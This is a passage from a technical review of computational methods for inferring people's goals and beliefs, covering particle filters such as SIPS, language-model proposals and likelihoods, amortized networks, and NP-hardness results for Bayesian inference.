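Rejuvenation can bring back a lost hypothesis. But the filter has to check the changed particle against all the behaviour so far, so each rejuvenation takes more computation as the walk gets longer.

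### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

A particle filter saves little computation if every particle requires a complete plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) therefore combines a particle filter with their model of people who plan only part of the way ahead.

The modelled agent plans with a version of A*, a standard search method. A* rates each state s by f(s), the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate, or heuristic, of the distance from there to the goal. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest f(s) next, but the modelled agent picks its next state with a probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so it sometimes explores a worse one, more often when γ is larger. Before each search it draws a random limit on how many states to explore, which averaged 38 in the main experiments. When it reaches the limit, it follows whatever partial plan it has.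 It searches again at the end of that plan, or sooner if something unexpected happens.

Each SIPS particle holds a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, SIPS checks whether the particle's plan covers that moment. If it does, SIPS takes the next action from the plan. If not, it runs the planner for one more stretch, which few particles need at any given step.

SIPS then weights each particle by how well its predicted state matches the observed one, allowing for only a little error in the observations. In the gridworlds, a particle that places the agent one cell too far left gets about 3,000 times less weight than one that places it correctly. A few steps can therefore be strong evidence for a goal, but a particle with the right goal and a slightly different route can lose nearly all its weight.

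Rejuvenation in SIPS can correct a particle in two ways. It can propose a different goal, favouring goals that look close to the agent's current position, or it can find roughly where the particle's predicted path departed from the agent's actual path and replan from there.

The short plans save computation, but they are also an assumption about how people plan. They add a hidden variable, the plan, which makes the exact posterior harder to compute, although each hypothesis needs much less computation. SIPS therefore has the wrong model of someone who plans far ahead. In tests on agents that acted optimally, it still ranked the true goal first in 80 per cent of cases in both puzzles the researchers tried, because a good heuristic often points a short search in the right direction.

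### Accuracy and running time in 2020

The 2020 experiments used four puzzles. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent collects single-use keys to reach one of three gems. Block Words, a version of the letter-stacking puzzle that Ramírez and Geffner used, has five possible words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 combinations of attacks on up to ten servers.

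Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two methods that sum over every goal. The first uses value iteration to compute a Boltzmann policy for each goal. Most of the puzzles have too many states for a full table of values, so this method updates up to 250,000 randomly sampled states. The second, adapted from Ramírez and Geffner, finds the best remaining plan for every goal after every step. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a suboptimal trajectory, with the average time per step in brackets.

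| Puzzle | Goals | States | SIPS | Value iteration | New plan for every goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.67 (2.3 s) | 0.92 (0.16 s) | 1.00 (7.7 s) |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.70 (0.87 s) | 0.33 (133 s) | 0.83 (3.1 s) |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.97 (4.4 s) | 0.53 (61 s) | 1.00 (39 s) |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.80 (27 s) | 0.05 (1,040 s) | 1.00 (330 s) |

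These are laptop times from 2020, and value iteration ran in a different programming language on a faster processor, so only large differences are informative. In Taxi, the one puzzle small enough for value iteration to converge, it was faster and more accurate than SIPS. In the larger puzzles it mostly failed. When the researchers focused it on the states the agents would later visit, it did about as well as SIPS, but an observer watching live wouldn't know those states in advance.

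Planning afresh for every goal was the most accurate method in all four puzzles and took between 3 and 12 times as long as SIPS. It assumes that every goal is still achievable, but this hardly affects its results in the table because most of these puzzles do not allow irreversible failure. In one trajectory from Doors, Keys & Gems, the agent walks past two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem, which leaves it unable to reach the gem. Planning afresh then gave all three gems the same probability, while value iteration gave the red gem the highest probability. SIPS, running with rejuvenation, identified the blue gem, because a short search guided by distance would often lead to this mistake.

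SIPS used ten particles per goal in the timed comparison, for a total of 30 to 200. Because it had more particles than there were goals, all of the time it saved came from shorter plans.

SIPS could still drop a goal by resampling, and the results for Intrusion Detection suggest that it did. The average probability it gave to the true goal was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. We would expect that spread if SIPS was certain of the true goal in four fifths of the trajectories and gave it no probability in the rest. The figures were the same at the halfway and three-quarter points, so more evidence did not help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had turned rejuvenation off for these tests because it is hard to tune and can require a lot of extra planning.

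The evidence that SIPS resembles human judgement is preliminary, because it comes from a pilot study with eight participants according to the main text and five according to the supplement. Across ten trajectories, SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for value iteration with advance knowledge of the trajectories. The gap was clearest when an agent turned back to fetch a second key. The blue gem immediately became the more likely goal in both people's judgements and SIPS's inferences, while the yellow gem remained more likely under the Boltzmann model, which explained the reversal as a random error.

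### Hundreds of possible goals

An observer can give each possible word its own particles when there are only five, but has to choose which words to consider when there are hundreds. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a version of Block Words in which the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Each scenario had between 145 and 807 such words.

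Their model bases its guesses on what is visible. If someone has stacked "i" on top of "nk", a simple statistical model of English spelling might complete the fragment as "pink". The filter then checks whether the person's moves make sense for spelling that word. If the next move puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes implausible, because the person would have to take the "t" off again to spell it.

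After each action, the model proposes N new words as possible goals and weights them as in importance sampling, using all the moves so far. It then updates the words it already had, resamples the combined set down to N and merges duplicates. Planning is also limited to a search budget of 100, so this method drops both unlikely goals and long plans. The exact calculation in the study used the same limited planner on every word.

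| Method | Words kept | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | all | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Proposals with filtering | 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Proposals with filtering | 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Proposals with filtering | 50 | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Proposals alone | 20 | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

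With 20 particles, the filter was about 17 times as fast as exact inference. This time the speedup came from considering fewer words, since the computation per word was of the same order in both methods. Adding particles made the answer more consistent from run to run but no more accurate on average. With two particles, a single run gives a nearly useless estimate because the standard deviation is larger than the probability.

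Planning with a more thorough search method raised average accuracy to 0.204 for the filter with 20 particles and to 0.186 for exact inference, but made both about five times slower.

With correct weights and enough particles, the particle filter would agree with the exact calculation, so its advantage must come from its errors. The exact posterior gives some probability to hundreds of words that the letters on the table don't suggest, while the filter mostly leaves them out. Omitting those words helps when the true word is one the letters do suggest, as was probably the case in most of these scenarios. The advantage may not hold for more unusual goals.

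The number of draws needed depends on how well the proposals match the posterior, so poor proposals should reduce accuracy most when there are few particles. A cruder version of the model completed a random tower instead of the one the person had just touched. With two particles, its accuracy was 0.115, compared with 0.153 for the better proposals. With 50, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 0.160 and 0.176.

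### Comparison with people's guesses

The researchers showed the scenarios to 100 people, who typed their guesses and could add or remove words at each pause. They scored each model by how much its probabilities overlapped with people's, from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (identical). The filter scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and unfiltered proposals between 0.30 and 0.32. Two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44.

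These differences are small, and the researchers tuned the filter's settings on the same responses. They also left out 139 of the 800 responses because the participants only ever added guesses. The researchers assumed these people had misunderstood the task, but some may instead have been slow to abandon an idea, which is one of the behaviours under study.

Individual scenarios are more informative than the averages. In one, the final block ruled out "make" and "fake" in favour of "take". People inferred this, and exact inference and the filter gave the same result. The unfiltered proposals did not, so people were doing more than completing words.

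In another scenario, the goal was "chump", but the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability after ten actions. Most people did not think of it until the twelfth and last action, and the filter with two particles did not guess it any earlier. "Chump" is an uncommon word, and exact inference includes such words from the start, while the filter includes one only once it is generated as a guess.

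A third kind of scenario began with moves that suggested the wrong word. Both people and the two-particle filter still favored "atom" and "custom" after eight actions. With more particles, the filter recovered sooner than people did, because it proposed new words at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may look for new explanations only when they seem to need them.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

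In SIPS, bad moves come from bad planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistakes that people make. At each step, the modelled agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it means "pear", and it may carry out an action it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

When people saw "paer", they immediately inferred "pear", but a Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there. Over the 16 trajectories in each puzzle, the full model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in Doors, Keys & Gems and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than any simpler model.

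The simpler models did as well or slightly better on some kinds of mistake. A model that allowed only for slips of action matched people's inferences about such slips in Doors, Keys & Gems slightly better than the full model did. The Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes in Block Words, probably because the agent corrected them within one or two moves, so they looked like slips. The extra hidden variables mattered most for misspellings and for plans that went wrong for a long time.

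Alanqary and colleagues also used more computation. They ran 100 particles per goal, ten times as many as in the 2020 speed tests, and averaged ten runs for each result. The filter still covers every goal on a short list, so it saves computation only in the planning.

Participants noticed that something had gone wrong in 81 per cent of the relevant trajectories in one puzzle and 70 per cent in the other, but correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time.

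### Beliefs and fading memories

A particle can represent a belief as well as a goal. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) put some of the keys in Doors, Keys & Gems inside closed boxes. The player knows what is in each box but the observer does not, so a detour to a box is evidence about both what the player wants and what they think is inside. The model's judgements correlated with those of 100 people at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs.

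That study gave one particle to every combination of goal and box contents, as Ying and colleagues later did in the treasure game. Because nothing in the puzzle happens by chance, the filter cannot drop a hypothesis, and its weights are exact apart from any error in the planner's cost estimates. The researchers recommend sampling a representative set when there are too many combinations. The model also assumes that the player's beliefs are true, so it could not represent the colleague who walks to an empty coffee pot.

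In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model someone whose beliefs become false through forgetting. A simulated agent looks at an object in one room, then walks to the matching object at one of two exits. At each step, it may lose any of its memories of what it saw, with a probability θ that differs from agent to agent. An agent with θ = 0.7 often turns back to check, and one with θ = 1 doesn't look at all and picks an exit at random.

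Forward recursion doesn't help much here. Losing an old memory changes the agent's belief retroactively, so the observer would have to keep a number for every possible set of memories, and the number of sets grows with time. According to Zhu, Katt and Kaski, exact inference takes computation on the order of Sᵗ × t! for S states and t steps. They use a nested particle filter instead. Its outer particles are values of θ, and each has its own inner set of particles for what the agent might currently remember. Each update takes computation on the order of (number of outer particles) × (number of inner particles) × t × S.

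After 100 steps, the estimate of θ was off by less than 0.01 on average. The test was favourable because the simulated agents forgot exactly as the filter assumed and their goal was known. The filter can drop unlikely memories but does not shorten any plans. The researchers had trained a complete policy beforehand for each of 11 values of θ.

### Tracking movement and assisting with a robot arm

When a formula can solve part of a problem exactly, the particles have less to cover. Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, infer where a moving agent is heading from noisy observations of its path. They assume that the agent steers by a known rule, solve exactly for the part of its motion that follows linear equations with Gaussian noise, and use particles for the rest. This method needs fewer samples than an ordinary particle filter,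 and it was fast and accurate for agents that followed the assumed rule.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of proposing goals to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model proposes goals, such as opening the oven, from a description of the scene. The filter gives more weight to goals for which the robot would move in the direction the person is steering. If one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, the robot starts to help, but 90 per cent of the movement still comes from the person.

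The system deliberately drops unlikely goals. It collects proposals until it estimates that at least 95 per cent of further ones would be repeats, then discards any goal that came up only once. Two safeguards limit the harm this can do. No goal's probability can rise above 0.95, so with two candidates, evidence favouring the weaker one by 19 to 1 is always enough to make them equally likely. The robot also hands back full control when the person's movements point away from every goal on the list. It could not detect this from the weights alone, because they add up to one even if all the hypotheses are wrong.

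Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to the three alternatives, which included steering the arm without help. With the system, participants completed tasks about as often and as quickly as they did unaided, but spent less of that time operating the joystick.

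## Neural networks and language models that stand in for parts of the calculation

Sampling and filtering mainly reduce the number of hypotheses an observer evaluates, but each evaluation still needs a planner. A trained model can map behaviour directly to a posterior, estimate how probable an action is under a given hypothesis, or propose hypotheses to evaluate.

| What the model replaces | What it has to learn | What remains to compute at use | Main source of error |
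|---|---|---|---|
| All of Bayes' rule | Which mental states usually lie behind which behaviour | One pass through the network | Behaviour unlike the training examples, and limits on the form of the answer |
| The planner | What someone with a given goal and belief would do | A likelihood for each hypothesis at each step, then Bayes' rule | Wrong likelihoods, which multiply over the steps |
| The list of hypotheses | Which explanations are plausible in a given scene | Likelihoods and Bayes' rule for the suggested hypotheses | True explanations missing from the list |

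General-purpose language models can often estimate likelihoods or suggest hypotheses without further training, whereas a network that outputs the posterior usually needs training on the task.

### Networks that output the posterior

Amortized inference means training a network in advance to map observations to an approximate posterior in one pass. The computation used for training is spread over every later use.

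Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented an influential forerunner, ToMnet, in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) reports that ToMnet learned to predict several classes of agents with different preferences and ways of acting, and could then predict an agent's likely behaviour from only a few actions. But it summarised each agent as a list of unlabelled numbers, none of which was guaranteed to represent a particular desire or belief.

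*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with separate outputs for desires and beliefs. In its simulations, pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and believes each place is either open or closed. These beliefs can combine in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways, but the network has only 24 belief outputs, one probability per place.

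The training data were 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians, labelled with their true preferences, beliefs and destinations. To make a prediction, the network receives ten of a pedestrian's past walks, five recent ones and the current walk so far. It uses them to estimate the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs. For example, someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may believe it has closed. The network then predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path.

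Doering and colleagues compared it with an inverse planner that knows roughly how the simulated pedestrians choose their routes and estimates their preferences from past visits. They treat this planner as close to the best possible. The table shows how often each method identified the destination when the pedestrians had belief patterns that did not occur in training.

| Share of the walk seen | Familiar pedestrians: network | Familiar pedestrians: planner | New pedestrians: network | New pedestrians: planner |
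|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.4% | 24.8% | 17.3% | 29.8% |
| 50% | 34.4% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 75% | 47.9% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 51.9% | 94.4% | 55.9% | 94.2% |

The network nearly matches the planner halfway through a walk but falls far behind by the end. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last step, the one that shows where the person stopped.

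The network's belief estimates are weaker than its predictions of destinations. It classified 76 per cent of beliefs correctly, but no pedestrian thought that more than 5 of the 24 places were closed, so always answering "open" would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time. The network detected some false beliefs, which that rule never would, but a version without the belief outputs predicted destinations about equally well.

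### What the variational objective rewards

A simulator can supply the true beliefs as labels, but nobody can record a real person's beliefs directly. Variational inference avoids the need for labels by scoring a network's answer on how well it explains the behaviour. If q(h) is the probability that the network gives to hypothesis h, the score is:

score = Σ q(h) × ln(P(a | h) × P(h)) − Σ q(h) × ln q(h)

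The first sum is higher when the network gives more probability to hypotheses that are plausible in advance and fit the actions. The second part, the entropy, is higher when the network spreads its probability over more hypotheses. Their sum, the score, equals ln Z minus the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior. Since ln Z does not depend on the network, raising the score brings q closer to the posterior without anyone having to calculate Z. The score can never exceed ln Z, the logarithm of the evidence, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

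In the coffee example, ln Z is −1.20. Three possible answers would score as follows.

| Network's answer | Fit | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for each hypothesis | −3.14 | 1.39 | −1.75 |
| Certain that she wants coffee and believes it is in the kitchen | −1.49 | 0 | −1.49 |
| The exact posterior | −2.04 | 0.84 | −1.20 |

On fit alone, the best answer would be complete certainty. The entropy term is what makes the exact posterior score highest.

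*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as the reward for training a language model. The model takes a record of someone's behaviour and outputs a short list of hypotheses with a probability for each. A planner or another language model supplies the likelihoods during training, but the trained model produces its list in one pass without either.

The method was tested in a simulated household, where an assistant has to guess what someone is doing, such as setting the table, and fetch what they need. With a trained model of 4 billion parameters, the assistant sped up tasks by 19.1 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the same model before training. An untrained model with 235 billion parameters sped them up by 12.3 per cent and used more than five times as much computation.

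Training without the entropy term reduced the speedup to 5.2 per cent, because the model became overconfident too early. Allowing only one hypothesis reduced it to 10.3 per cent. Removing the prior had a smaller effect, but without it the model can raise the likelihood of almost any action by listing every object in the house as part of the goal.

In a study with 12 people, the trained model sped up tasks by 19.7 per cent and Google's Gemini-3-Flash by 23.4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and time saved, so their experiments do not show how close the model's probabilities are to an exact posterior.

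### The price of one output per belief

A network with one output per mental variable, such as 24 separate probabilities for 24 places, treats the variables as independent given the observed behaviour. In the coffee example, the best independent approximation under the variational objective gives the most probable pair a probability of 0.76, close to the exact 0.75. But it gives "wants tea, believes lounge" only 0.016 instead of 0.083.

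The error can be much larger when a different desire would explain the same behaviour if paired with a different belief. For example, the colleague's five steps towards the kitchen have two equally probable explanations: she wants coffee and thinks it is there, or she wants tea and thinks that is there. Under the variational objective, the best answer that treats desire and belief as independent puts almost all the probability on one explanation, so the network might give a probability near 1 that she wants coffee when the correct probability is 0.5.

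Training on labels leads to a different error. The network would learn the correct probability of 0.5 for each desire and each belief, but multiplying these gives every combination a probability of 0.25, including the two in which she is walking away from the drink she wants.

In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) model residents' decisions during wildfires in California and Colorado. One part of their model uses independent outputs, while another keeps the links between beliefs. At each step, a resident either holds or does not hold each of six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might die".

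During training, a network estimates these beliefs from what the resident observed and did. It has one output for each of the six beliefs instead of one for each of their 64 combinations. With 15 beliefs, it would need 15 outputs instead of 32,768.

The other part of the model describes how beliefs change as news arrives. It has a term for each belief and each pair of beliefs, so that someone who fears for their home can be more likely to fear for their neighbourhood. Turning these terms into probabilities requires summing over all 2^K combinations of K beliefs. This part also makes the predictions after training, so the six-output network does not remove the exponential sum.

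Chen and colleagues compared the exact sum with two approximations. The mean-field method treats beliefs as independent, and the other method is MCMC.

| Method | Accuracy on immediate reactions, 6 beliefs | Accuracy on evacuation, 6 beliefs | Time, 6 beliefs | Time, 10 beliefs | Time, 15 beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.4% | 91.6% | 3.0 ms | 3.2 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Mean-field | 82.4% | 91.7% | 1.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 2.8 ms |
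| MCMC | 82.2% | 92.0% | 19.0 ms | 31.2 ms | 43.7 ms |

Going from 6 to 15 beliefs multiplies the number of combinations by 512, but the exact sum took only 23 per cent longer because a graphics processor handles many combinations at once. The running time cannot keep growing this slowly, since 30 beliefs have about a billion combinations. The accuracy figures compare predicted actions at six beliefs, so they do not measure how far the approximate posteriors were from the exact one, or how accurate the approximations are with more beliefs.

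Predicting actions well is also weak evidence that a model has inferred the right beliefs. The inferred beliefs had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41 with residents' own survey ratings. When Chen and colleagues removed a term that ties each output to the meaning of its belief statement, all six correlations became negative, so a high value for "my home would be damaged" tended to go with a low rating from the resident. Accuracy on immediate reactions still rose slightly to 87 per cent, while accuracy on evacuation fell to 86 per cent.

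### A language model in place of the planner

A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so it can estimate how probable an action is given a description of the scene, a goal and a belief. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a "scalable Bayesian planner" in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*. The planner answers questions about videos of a person looking for something in a simulated apartment. Each question offers two hypotheses about what the person wants and believes. The system works in five steps.

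1. Vision software and GPT-4 turn the video, a written description and the question into simple statements, such as "the pear is in the basket".
2. The system tracks where the person could still believe each object to be, given what they have seen.
3. A large language model, with 70 or 405 billion parameters, estimates the probability of each action under each hypothesis.
4. A small model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, corrects these estimates.
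5. The system combines the probabilities over all the steps and chooses the hypothesis with the higher total.

The correction relies on two copies of the small model, one of which has had extra training on actions from the simulator:

corrected probability ∝ large model × trained small model / untrained small model

Suppose the large model gives opening the cabinet a probability of 0.6 and opening the fridge 0.4. The small model gives each 0.5 before training, and 0.8 and 0.2 after. Multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the small model's trained probability to its untrained one gives 0.96 and 0.16. Rescaled to sum to 1, the corrected probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14. This method uses the large model's general knowledge without training that model further.

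Zhang and colleagues tested the system on MMToM-QA, a benchmark of 600 two-choice questions about 134 videos. The videos average about 36 actions each, and someone guessing at random would get 50 per cent of the questions right on average.

| Source of the likelihoods | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8B model, trained | 75.7% |
| 70B model, untrained | 66.6% |
| 70B model, trained directly | 71.9% |
| 70B model, corrected by the 8B model | 79.4% |
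| 405B model, untrained | 69.4% |
| 405B model, corrected by the 8B model | 81.3% |

The best earlier system scored 76.7 per cent and people scored 93.0 per cent. Much of the planner's accuracy comes from the trained small model, which reaches 75.7 per cent on its own. Without the correction, the 405B model was right on only 21 per cent of questions about the goal of someone whose beliefs had just changed. That is far below chance, so the model must have been making a systematic error. The correction raised accuracy on these questions to about 76 per cent.

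Training the 8B model took about eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that training the 405B model directly would require at least 50. The combined 8B and 70B models took about 1.5 seconds to answer each question, roughly the same as the 70B model alone.

The benchmark measures only whether the system chooses the right option, so a posterior of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound on the system's error, but the bound compares the corrected large model with a directly trained one, not with an exact posterior.

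Consistent errors in the likelihoods can make the posterior far too confident. If the language model overstates the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses by 10 per cent at every action, the ratio will be about 31 times too large after 36 actions. Unlike sampling error, this error does not shrink with more computation.

Newer systems have overtaken people on this benchmark. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.0 per cent with GPT-4o and 95.5 per cent with GPT-5.4. The system keeps a separate record of what each person saw, did and heard, and adjusts a language model's scores to fit that record. In a test where objects moved without a character seeing it, these records raised accuracy on the character's beliefs from 22 to 99 per cent. Liao and colleagues caution that the final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities, so answers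 with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80 per cent of the time.

### Comparing language models with an exact posterior

Gelpí and colleagues tested language models against an exact posterior. In their task, a person walks between rooms to reach one of three restaurants and can see whether each restaurant is open only from certain rooms. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's preferences, and all the methods used the same 20. A language model estimated the probabilities of the possible moves, with a separate request for each hypothesis at each step, and ordinary code then applied Bayes' rule.

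On one route, the person heads for the Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one without trying the Mexican one. This best fits someone who likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o, the combined method gave that hypothesis a probability of 48 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when the researchers asked GPT-4o for the posterior directly.

Over ten routes, the combined method's probabilities with GPT-4o correlated at 0.94 with the exact posterior, and the correlation was at least 0.55 for all seven language models tested. When the prompt did not ask for likelihoods, none of the models' answers correlated significantly with the exact posterior, even if it asked for step-by-step reasoning. When one prompt asked for the whole calculation, including the likelihoods, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini produced a significant correlation. Llama 3-70B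 also produced one when the likelihoods came from separate requests but the language model had to apply Bayes' rule itself. Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code therefore helps weaker models most.

A high correlation shows that the two sets of probabilities rise and fall together, but they can still differ in value. The test also covers only errors in the likelihoods, because the exact calculation used the same list of hypotheses. If the true explanation had been missing from that list, both methods would have given it zero probability.

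In a separate example, Gelpí and colleagues tested open-ended hypotheses by having the model infer a colleague's food preferences from four meals, three of which she chose because of illness or a lack of options. The combined method assigned 37 per cent probability to two of her true preferences, compared with 5 per cent for direct prompting, which mostly produced the inference that she liked plain food. There was no exact posterior for comparison. The researchers warn that a language model may also propose stereotyped explanations, and Bayes' rule can only be used to weigh the explanations that have been proposed.

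### Predicting a teammate's moves

A robot working with a person may have to infer the person's goal while both are still acting. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a building game. A person and a robot arm stack coloured pieces in a 4 by 4 by 4 grid. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the finished structure has to match both pictures.

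Ordinary inverse planning may require a separate plan for each set of beliefs the person might hold. The robot instead asks a language model what someone with each set of beliefs would plausibly do. The language model then compares these predictions with the person's actual moves, and the robot uses the result to update its probabilities. The amount of computation still grows with the number of candidate sets of beliefs, but each one requires only predicted actions rather than an optimal plan.

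Bad predictions could lead the robot to help with the wrong structure, but they cannot make it attempt an impossible move, because ordinary code checks that each piece is available, fits and has support. The code sends invalid moves back for revision.

In a pilot study, five people needed fewer steps and trusted the robot more when it inferred their goal than when it made no inference or followed a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning. Mangalindan and colleagues measured teamwork but not the accuracy of the robot's probabilities, and five people are too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

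### When training pays off

Training moves computation forward in time, and it reduces the total only if the observer uses the network often enough:

number of uses needed = cost of training / saving per use

If training takes eight hours and saves one second per question, the time saved matches the training time after 28,800 questions. Training may therefore be worthwhile for a household assistant that answers similar questions every day, but not for a researcher analysing a few hundred trajectories. Training may require a planner, as it did for MindZero in a grid world. If the researcher later changes the set of possible goals or the assumed value of β, the network may need more training, whereas enumeration can run again with the new assumptions.

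Neural networks and language models can also fail when people behave in unfamiliar ways. Zhang and colleagues tested the scalable Bayesian planner, developed for apartments, in five new settings, including outer space and a medieval castle, and its accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. Doering and colleagues' network did not become less accurate overall with new pedestrians, though it fell further behind the inverse planner early in their walks. But these tests changed the setting or the person's preferences and beliefs, not the basic pattern of behaviour. Doering and colleagues' simulated pedestrians, for example, always took a nearly shortest route to their goal. The tests therefore give little evidence of how accurate these methods would be for someone who wanders, forgets or deliberately misleads the observer.

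In such cases Z would be very small, but a network that outputs only a posterior does not calculate Z, so it may give no warning.

An observer can recover part of this warning by using the network's output as the proposal distribution for importance sampling, with a planner supplying the likelihoods. If even the best draw fits badly, the observer knows to consider other hypotheses. This requires some of the planning that the network was meant to avoid, but only for the hypotheses drawn. The importance weights can also correct the network's probabilities, if the network gives the true hypothesis enough probability to be drawn.

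## Proofs that approximation can be as hard as the exact calculation

Every approximation described so far fails in some cases: a chain gets stuck on one explanation, a filter drops the true goal, or a network is given unfamiliar behaviour. A better method might fix any one of these failures. But computer scientists have proved that if P and NP differ, as is widely assumed, no method, exact or approximate, can be both fast and reliable on every inference problem. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

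### What a hardness proof shows

Many of the proofs start from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they meet every condition on a list, such as "A or B or not C". Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method quickly finds a solution for every list that has one. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

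To prove that another problem is NP-hard, one can show how to rewrite any satisfiability puzzle, in polynomial time, as a case of that problem. This rewriting, called a reduction, means that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the puzzles.

A hardness proof concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, it rules out a method that is fast on every input, but not one that is fast on most inputs, or on all the inputs people actually encounter. It also describes how computation grows with input size, which may not matter for small problems. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare a method that takes n² steps with one that takes 2ⁿ. At 100,000 steps per second, both finish within about a hundredth of a second when n is 10. When n is 50, the first takes 25 milliseconds and the second about 357 years.

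### Exact and approximate probabilities

A Bayesian network gives the probabilities of each variable's values for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Most models of desires, beliefs and actions can take this form. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard.

A satisfiability puzzle with n variables can be turned into a simple network. Each variable becomes a fair coin flip, and a further variable, S, is true exactly when the flips meet every condition. If the puzzle has k solutions, the probability that S is true is k/2ⁿ. This probability is zero only if the puzzle has no solution, so calculating it exactly is enough to tell whether a solution exists.

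A rough estimate of this probability is easy to get but useless for solving the puzzle. With 100 variables and one solution, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Someone who flips all the coins a thousand times will almost certainly estimate it as zero, which is only a tiny error.

Mentalizing works in the other direction, because the observer has seen the outcome and wants to know the probability of its causes. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating such probabilities is also NP-hard, for any fixed error tolerance below 0.5.

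Suppose a method could always estimate the probability that A is true, given that S is true, with an error below 0.5. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so a solvable puzzle has a solution in which A is true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below one, so a solvable puzzle has a solution in which A is false. The observer can fix A accordingly, then do the same for B, then C. After n estimates, every variable has a value, and these values solve the puzzle if it has a solution. By comparison, always answering 0.5 without looking at the evidence gives an error of at most 0.5.

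Drawing even one exact sample from the posterior given that S is true is also hard, because that sample would be a solution to the puzzle.

### The most probable explanation

An observer may want only the most probable explanation, not the probability of every alternative. This explanation is the combination of values for all the unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the observations. Solomon Shimony proved in 1994 that finding it is NP-hard. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, notes that this is true even if every variable has only two values and at most two incoming and two outgoing links.

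It is also hard to tell whether a given explanation is the best one, or to find a better one. An observer who has found an explanation may therefore have no quick way to know whether to keep looking.

Finding an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one can also be hard. Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to guarantee an explanation whose probability is within any fixed ratio of the best, even if it need only be one-thousandth as probable. In the coin-flip network, for example, once the observer knows that S is true, every assignment that breaks a condition has a probability of zero, so any explanation with a probability above zero solves the puzzle.

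Leaving some variables out of the explanation can make the problem harder still. To find the most probable combination of goals, whatever the person believes, an observer has to compare many combinations and sum over the possible beliefs for each one. Kwisthout reports that this version remains NP-hard even in some networks with a treewidth of 2. Finding the most probable values of all the variables together is quick at that treewidth.

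### Why approximation is not enough by itself

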